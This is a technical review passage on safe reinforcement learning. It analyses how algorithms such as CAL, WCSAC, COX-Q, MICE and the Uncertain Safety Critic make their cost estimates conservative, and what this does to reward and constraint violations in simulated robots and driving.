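An algorithm can add a safety margin to its cost estimates in three places, with different effects. In the dual update, only the average margin matters. By the equilibrium formula J = d − b, raising every estimate by 3 has the same effect on λ as lowering the budget by 3. In the policy update, a uniform margin has no effect, but a larger margin on poorly understood actions steers the policy away from them. In the critic's training targets, bootstrapping accumulates the margin, just as it accumulates an underestimate.

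A small margin lowers reward by about λ units for each unit of unused budget. In the example where the best reward is 10√J and λ = 1 at a budget of 25, a margin of 2 lowers reward by about 2 units. A margin of 10 lowers it by 11.3, because reward falls faster as the permitted cost shrinks.

### CAL step by step

CAL (Conservative Augmented Lagrangian), an off-policy algorithm by Wu and colleagues, makes its policy and dual updates conservative, but not its critics' targets. It trains several cost critics on the same data, six on Safety Gym tasks and four on speed-limited robots. The critics share an architecture and differ only in their initial weights. Each one learns from a slowly updated copy of itself.

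For any state and action, CAL then computes an upper bound,

U(s, a) = mean of the predictions + k × their standard deviation.

The standard deviation measures how much the critics' predictions differ. If six critics predict 2.0, 2.2, 2.4, 2.6, 2.8 and 3.0, the mean is 2.5 and the standard deviation is 0.34. With k = 0.5, the value Wu and colleagues used on all tasks but one, the bound is 2.67.

The policy update penalises U instead of the mean, which can change how two actions rank by cost. Suppose one action has a mean predicted cost of 3.0 and a standard deviation of 0.2, and another has a mean of 2.8 and a standard deviation of 1.0. Their bounds are 3.1 and 3.3, so the update penalises the first action less, despite its higher mean, because its predicted cost is less uncertain.

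The dual update compares the batch average of U with the budget. With a nominal budget of 2.5, the six predictions above would raise λ even though their mean equals the budget.

The last component is the quadratic penalty of an augmented Lagrangian. In practice, it replaces λ in the policy update with

λ̃ = max(0, λ + c(average U − d)),

where c is a fixed constant, 10 on most tasks. If λ = 1 and the average bound is 0.1 above the nominal budget, the penalty weight doubles to 2. If the average bound is 0.1 below, the weight drops to zero. For 1,000-step episodes at γ = 0.99, a gap of 0.1 corresponds to only about one unit of episode cost, so the policy responds sharply near the limit.

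Wu and colleagues designed the penalty and the bound to work together. The penalty keeps the policy in a small region by pushing it back when it crosses the limit and relaxing when it is within the limit. Most new data then come from that region, so the critics' estimates there move closer together and the margin shrinks. A proof supports the first step, the penalty's effect on the policy, by showing that with a large enough c, the combined squared speed of the policy and the multiplier falls steadily near a local optimum. The proof treats the bound as a given function, so it does not show that the bound becomes accurate.

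### Where CAL's true cost settles

At equilibrium, the average bound equals d. The quadratic term is then zero and λ̃ = λ, so the penalty does not change where the cost settles. Write b for the average bias of the critics' mean and σ for their average disagreement. The average bound is J + b + kσ, and setting it equal to d gives

J = d − (b + kσ).

The true cost therefore settles below the budget by the remaining overestimate. For this gap to close, the critics' estimates must converge (σ → 0) and their mean must become accurate (b → 0). Wu and colleagues expect both to happen as data accumulate, but the estimates can converge on an inaccurate value.

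Suppose the budget d is 25, the critics' mean underestimates the true cost by 10, and their early disagreement adds 15 to the estimate. The true cost then settles at 20, within the budget. As the critics come to agree, the added 15 shrinks to zero and the true cost rises to 35, which exceeds the budget even though the critics' agreement makes the estimate look more reliable.

Wu and colleagues did not see this on Hopper and PointButton2, the two tasks where they tracked the bound. The critics' disagreement decayed towards zero. Apart from an early phase on PointButton2, the bound overestimated cost and gradually approached the cost measured in test episodes. The critics' mean must therefore have been roughly accurate late in training.

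### What the ablations show

Wu and colleagues varied k and left the rest of CAL unchanged. A larger k generally lowered cost in both training and test episodes, but too large a value also reduced reward. With k = 0, violations were much more common, and cost never settled within the budget on PointButton2 or CarButton1, even though CAL still had the ensemble and the quadratic penalty.

Because k changes the policy update and the dual update together, the ablation does not show which use of the bound mattered. In the dual update, a margin works like a stricter budget, which a designer could set without an ensemble. If the benefit came from steering the policy away from uncertain actions, a stricter budget would not reproduce it. Comparing CAL with a k = 0 version trained on a lower budget would distinguish between the two explanations.

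Removing the quadratic penalty (c = 0) caused severe oscillations that hurt both reward and safety. A very large c slowed the growth of reward because it heavily penalized every step across the cautious limit. Using more critics generally lowered cost, though the effect was small on Hopper and PointButton2 and larger on the harder CarButton2.

CAL also did well outside simulation, on the advertising platform where the bidding policy could change only once a week. The four-week trial used 204.8 million bidding records from 47,244 advertisers and required a minimum return on each advertiser's spending. In the last two weeks, CAL brought in the highest payments and had violation rates of 18.2% and 17.3%, while the lowest rates among the other four algorithms were 20.9% and 19.5%. The trial compared whole algorithms, so it does not isolate the effect of the cautious estimate, and a violation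 rate of 17% is still far from reliable compliance.

### Errors that all critics share

Disagreement measures only the part of the error that differs between critics. If every critic predicts 1 when the true cost is 3, the standard deviation is zero and the bound is 1, whatever the value of k.

The earlier selection example shows how much this matters. Two actions have the same true cost, and each critic's prediction for each action has an error with standard deviation 2. The policy now chooses the action whose bound, computed from six critics with k = 0.5, is lower. The correlation in the table is between different critics' errors for the same action.

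| Correlation between critics | Average margin added | Average loss from selection | Bound minus true cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.87 | 0.49 | +0.38 |
| 0.5 | 0.61 | 0.87 | −0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.27 | 1.08 | −0.81 |
| 1 | 0 | 1.13 | −1.13 |

When the critics' errors are independent, averaging the ensemble reduces the underestimation caused by action selection, and the margin more than offsets what remains. Both effects weaken as the correlation rises. At a correlation of 0.9, the bound still underestimates the chosen action's cost by 0.81, not much better than the 1.13 from a single critic. Raising k to 2 would offset this error, but the k needed depends on the correlation.

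Critics in an ensemble are likely to share errors. They train on the same replay buffer, so none of them can learn about a danger that is missing from the data. Their targets use actions from the same policy, which favours actions whose cost the ensemble as a whole underestimates. They all lag behind when the policy changes. If discounted critics are compared with an undiscounted budget, they will also be wrong by the same factor, regardless of the ensemble's size.

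Shared errors would also explain the underestimation that remained when Gao and colleagues used two critics. Li and colleagues say the main limitation of COX-Q is the reliability of its uncertainty estimates. Its critics all train towards a common pool of predictions, which may suppress disagreement about unfamiliar situations. Li and colleagues suggest making the critics more diverse, for instance by giving each a different fixed random function as a starting assumption. This could increase disagreement where data are scarce, but it would not reveal an error in the training targets.

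Ensemble disagreement is therefore a useful sign that data are scarce, but not a test for bias. Detecting a shared bias requires comparing the critics' estimates with measured costs.

### Why frequent updates can make CAL too cautious

Li and colleagues report only in words, without learning curves or costs, that CAL's high update rate made policies too conservative with binary costs.

Part of the cause may be that CAL updates the multiplier λ at every training update, so 20 updates per step also make λ move 20 times as fast relative to new data. Suppose the average bound is 1 above the nominal budget and the step size for λ is 0.0005. Over a 400-step episode, λ rises by 0.2 with one update per step and by 4 with 20. By the time the agent has collected enough new episodes to correct the critics, the penalty may be far too high.

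The critics may also contribute. When only a few stored transitions have a cost, training on them repeatedly could make the networks generalise differently to nearby states. Their disagreement would raise the bound there, the policy would avoid those states, and the agent would collect little data to lower the estimates. With a dense cost such as speed, every transition provides information about the cost, so both problems should correct themselves sooner.

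Neither explanation has direct evidence. Keeping 20 critic updates per step but updating λ only once would show how much of the problem comes from the multiplier. The finding also affects how to read the comparisons below, since Li and colleagues ran CAL with one update per step and without one of its ensemble techniques.

### Caution about bad luck

WCSAC replaces the expected cost with conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average cost in the worst fraction of outcomes. Wu and colleagues tested it with this fraction set to 10%. According to Li and colleagues, WCSAC uses the CVaR estimate in both the policy update and the dual update.

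CVaR accounts for how much the cost varies between episodes, whereas CAL's margin accounts for uncertainty about the average cost and should shrink as the critics learn. Even a perfect critic's CVaR estimate would therefore be above the average cost. If episode costs were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10, the worst 10% would average 17.5 above the mean. Under a CVaR budget of 25, the mean cost would settle at 7.5.

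A tail estimate of cost is the right quantity to constrain if the designer is concerned about rare disasters, but it is too conservative if the budget is meant to limit the average cost, because most of the budget then goes unused. Suppose an episode costs 100 with probability p and nothing otherwise. A budget of 25 on the average allows p = 25%, whereas the same budget on the mean of the worst 10% of episodes allows only p = 2.5%.

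Tail estimates do not remove critic bias, because the algorithm must learn the spread of costs as well as the mean. WCSAC learns the variance by temporal-difference learning. Wu and colleagues found this less stable than using the standard deviation of an ensemble, and suggest it as one reason WCSAC did worse than CAL in their tests.

Li and colleagues' COX-Q algorithm combines both kinds of caution. Each of its five cost critics predicts a set of quantiles. During training, the algorithm pools these quantiles into a common target, which makes learning steadier. On speed-limited robots, it also drops the lowest cost quantiles from the pool. This raises the targets, and the increase accumulates through bootstrapping.

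On the navigation tasks, costs and goal rewards are sparse, so dropping quantiles could suppress learning. COX-Q therefore keeps all 32 and uses an upper bound based on the highest 16 in both updates. For a normal distribution, the average of the upper half alone is 0.8 standard deviations above the mean. With a nominal budget of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 0.5, the mean discounted cost would settle at 0.6, or about 6 per episode under a budget of 10.

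This may explain why training and test costs both settled below the limit on the navigation tasks even though the critics' bias converged to zero. An unbiased estimate of the mean would bring the cost up to the budget, but the updates used the higher tail estimate. Despite the unused budget, COX-Q earned at least as much reward as the other off-policy algorithms, with the clearest advantage on CarButton1, CarButton2 and PointPush1.

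*COP-Q* (Li, Zanger and colleagues, 2026) adjusts the amount of caution to the multiplier λ. The method adds a multiple of the critics' disagreement to the predicted cost, in both the critics' targets and the policy update. The formula implies that this addition is proportional to λ/√(1 + λ²), so it is zero at λ = 0, 71% of its maximum at λ = 1 and close to the maximum at high λ. When the reward and cost critics have equally large independent errors, the underestimate from action selection depends on λ in the same way. The correction can therefore follow the selection bias as λ changes, but at λ = 0 it gives no protection against underestimation from rare costs.

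COP-Q also avoids an unnecessarily low reward estimate by estimating how errors in reward and cost vary together. Many algorithms instead take a low estimate of reward and a high estimate of cost separately. COP-Q needs at least three critics to estimate this relationship, and a standard deviation computed from three predictions is typically off by about half, so the correction may be noisy.

### Extra cost near remembered danger

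Gao and colleagues concentrate caution where the agent has already been unsafe. Their on-policy method, MICE (Memory-driven Intrinsic Cost Estimation), stores the states in which the previous policy incurred a cost. For each new state, it finds the ten nearest stored states and computes an extra cost c_I, which grows as they get closer. The critic's target becomes

y = c + βc_I + γ × (predicted cost of the next state).

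The correction factor β sets how much weight the memory gets. MICE compares the critic's estimate with the discounted cost measured along the current policy's trajectories. It raises β if the critic underestimates and lowers it if the critic overestimates. This comparison can detect an error that every critic in an ensemble would share.

The extra cost affects both the policy update and the λ update. The policy update uses cost advantages that include βc_I. In the PID version, the signal for λ is the current policy's cost plus the predicted change in cost, which also includes βc_I. If the critic is otherwise accurate and the policy has stopped changing, the signal is J + I, where I is the discounted total of the extra costs. The true cost therefore settles at d − I. An extra cost averaging 0.005 per step gives I = 0.5 at γ = 0.99, so a nominal budget of d = 2.5 would leave the true discounted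 cost at 2.0.

To make the critic converge to the true cost, the update rule also multiplies β by γ^n, where n is the number of updates so far. At γ = 0.99, this factor is 0.37 at the hundredth update and 0.007 at the five-hundredth. As written, the rule removes the extra cost late in training even if the critic still underestimates. The convergence proof depends on the extra cost vanishing, but this also prevents MICE from correcting a lasting bias.

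In the experiments, the measured bias approached zero. MICE stayed within the cost limit more reliably than CPO and the PID Lagrangian method while earning similar or better reward on most tasks. It also kept the policy within a limit of zero on a goal-reaching task.

In an ablation, Gao and colleagues replaced the memory-based cost with constants of 3, 5 and 15 to test whether any addition to the cost would suffice. All three constants reduced reward, and the agent violated the constraint more often with 5 than with 3.

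A uniform constant does not help the policy distinguish dangerous states from safe ones, so the loss of reward is unsurprising. The increase in violations is harder to explain, since a larger constant should make the constraint stricter. The description does not specify whether the constant was added at every step or only once. If it was added at every step, a constant of 3 would add 300 to the discounted cost at γ = 0.99, far above the limit of 25. No policy would then appear safe, and comparing constants of 3 and 5 would provide little evidence about moderate overestimation. The ablation does support the narrower conclusion of Gao and colleagues that adding more to the estimate does not necessarily reduce violations.

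MICE can only store unsafe states that the agent has already visited. It also stores every state with a positive cost, so noisy cost signals would fill the memory with harmless states. For that case, Gao and colleagues suggest instead storing states whose expected future cost exceeds a threshold, though this reintroduces the critic's errors into the correction.

### Collisions and timeouts in driving tests

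Driving simulations can show both unsafe and overcautious behaviour. Li and colleagues trained several algorithms for 512,000 steps in three traffic scenarios, then ran each trained policy 2,000 times per scenario. Colliding, leaving the road or driving on the wrong side each had a cost of 10. A run timed out if the car did not reach its goal within 60 seconds.

TQC-ORAC uses quantile critics like those of COX-Q but explores differently. It looks for actions with higher reward and lower cost but does not limit the cost of exploring.

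| Algorithm | Intersection, collisions | T-junction, collisions | Overtaking, collisions | Overtaking, timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC-Lagrangian | 33 | 55 | 194 | 2 |
| CAL | 23 | 36 | 186 | 1 |
| TQC-ORAC | 18 | 28 | 97 | 887 |
| COX-Q | 12 | 21 | 99 | 0 |

At the intersection, the methods with cautious cost estimates had fewer collisions than SAC with an ordinary multiplier (SAC-Lagrangian), and they committed no serious traffic violations, against 18 for SAC-Lagrangian. The gap between 33 and 12 collisions is about three standard errors, so chance in the test runs is unlikely to explain it, but the gap between 33 and 23 is only 1.3. Li and colleagues trained each algorithm with a single random seed, so the ranking could have been different with another seed.

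Methods with lower test costs were not always safer during training. At the intersection, CAL had 739 unsafe events while collecting data, compared with 1,123 for COX-Q and 1,755 for SAC-Lagrangian. For a car learning on real roads, having fewer unsafe events during training might matter more than CAL's 11 extra collisions in 2,000 test runs.

TQC-ORAC is the clearest case of lost performance. Its car hesitated until time ran out in 887 of the overtaking runs (44%), yet it was no safer than COX-Q, which had about as many collisions and never timed out.

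This is excess conservatism in the sense that reward was given up without any gain in safety, but the true cost still exceeded the budget. The limit was 0.01 per episode, which allows one unsafe run in 1,000, and TQC-ORAC had 50 unsafe runs per 1,000 in this scenario. Even COX-Q had seven per 1,000 at the intersection. When no trained policy meets the limit, λ keeps rising, and a high penalty can make a policy hesitant without making it safe.

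The timeouts are also weak evidence against cautious critics, because TQC-ORAC and COX-Q both used quantile critics and Li and colleagues compared them to isolate the effect of exploration. They attribute COX-Q's lack of timeouts to exploration in directions that improve both reward and cost.

### The objection to uniform caution

The critic in *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* deliberately overestimates cost. Its training objective adds a term to the usual temporal-difference error that raises predicted cost for actions the current policy would choose and lowers it for actions in the replay buffer. The critic therefore predicts a high cost for actions unlike any in the data until the agent tries them.

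Bethell, Gerasimou and colleagues (2025), in *Safe But Not Sorry*, object that such critics raise cost estimates across large regions, making dangerous states hard to distinguish from merely unfamiliar ones. The policy then gets weak or misleading cost gradients near real hazards. In safe regions, the inflated cost competes with reward and stalls improvement. They add that at high λ the critic may mark nearly every action as unsafe.

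The objection combines an error in level with an error in ordering. Adding the same amount to every cost estimate would only waste part of the cost budget. Overestimation blurs the difference between hazardous and safe states only if it adds more where the true cost is low. Suppose the true future cost is 4.0 beside a hazard and 0.5 on open floor, and the critic reports 4.5 and 3.0. The difference shrinks from 3.5 to 1.5, so λ would have to be 2.3 times as large to push the policy away from the hazard equally hard. The multiplier does not appear in the critic's loss, so a high λ could saturate the critic only indirectly, by changing the policy and the data.

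Their alternative, the Uncertain Safety Critic, varies the strength of the conservative term. For each stored transition, it estimates how far the critic's parameters would move if that sample changed slightly. A large shift indicates that the critic has little other data to rely on. The method gives such samples more weight, and doubles the weight if their predicted cost is above the batch average. For the most uncertain samples, it also builds artificial cost targets from nearby samples that the critic predicts confidently, and trains on those targets. The sign of the published loss is puzzling, because minimising it lowers predicted cost for random actions and raises it for recorded ones, the reverse of the stated aim. The released code is therefore worth checking before repeating the work.

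A shorter version of the paper by Bethell, Gerasimou and colleagues (2026) reports results on six tasks. The table shows mean reward and cost per episode for four of them.

| Task and budget | Ordinary critic, reward / cost | Conservative critic, reward / cost | Uncertain Safety Critic, reward / cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| CarGoal2, 5 | 7.54 / 5.65 | 8.65 / 5.28 | 8.84 / 5.05 |
| CarButton1, 5 | 5.12 / 5.96 | 5.48 / 5.57 | 6.38 / 6.01 |
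| CarButton2, 5 | 2.48 / 4.04 | 6.45 / 6.49 | 7.69 / 6.32 |
| HalfCheetah, 0.1 | 3.19 / 0.32 | 4.13 / 2.71 | 3.76 / 0.20 |

The new critic earned the most reward on the three car tasks, but its mean cost exceeded the budget on all four tasks shown. It met the budget only on the other two, an easier goal-reaching task and a robot arm. The headline reduction in violations of about 40% comes from CarButton1, where its cost was 6.01, compared with 9.50 for an agent trained without any constraint. Its cost on that task was higher than the conservative critic's.

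These results do not show that uniform caution leaves budget unused. The conservative critic's mean cost was above the budget on five of the six tasks, so its weaker reward must have had another cause, such as poor gradients.

Some evidence for that cause comes from CarGoal2, where Bethell and colleagues compared each critic's map of predicted costs with the true map. The mean squared error of the cost gradient was 1.95 for the conservative critic, 0.58 for the ordinary one and 0.10 for theirs. Their error was 83% lower than the ordinary critic's, which is the improvement they advertise, and 95% lower than the conservative critic's. However, the conservative critic had the smallest error on a separate measure of the contrast between safe and unsafe areas, 0.04 against 0.08 for the new method. It apparently separated safe areas from unsafe ones well but gave the policy poor guidance on which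 way to move near the boundary.
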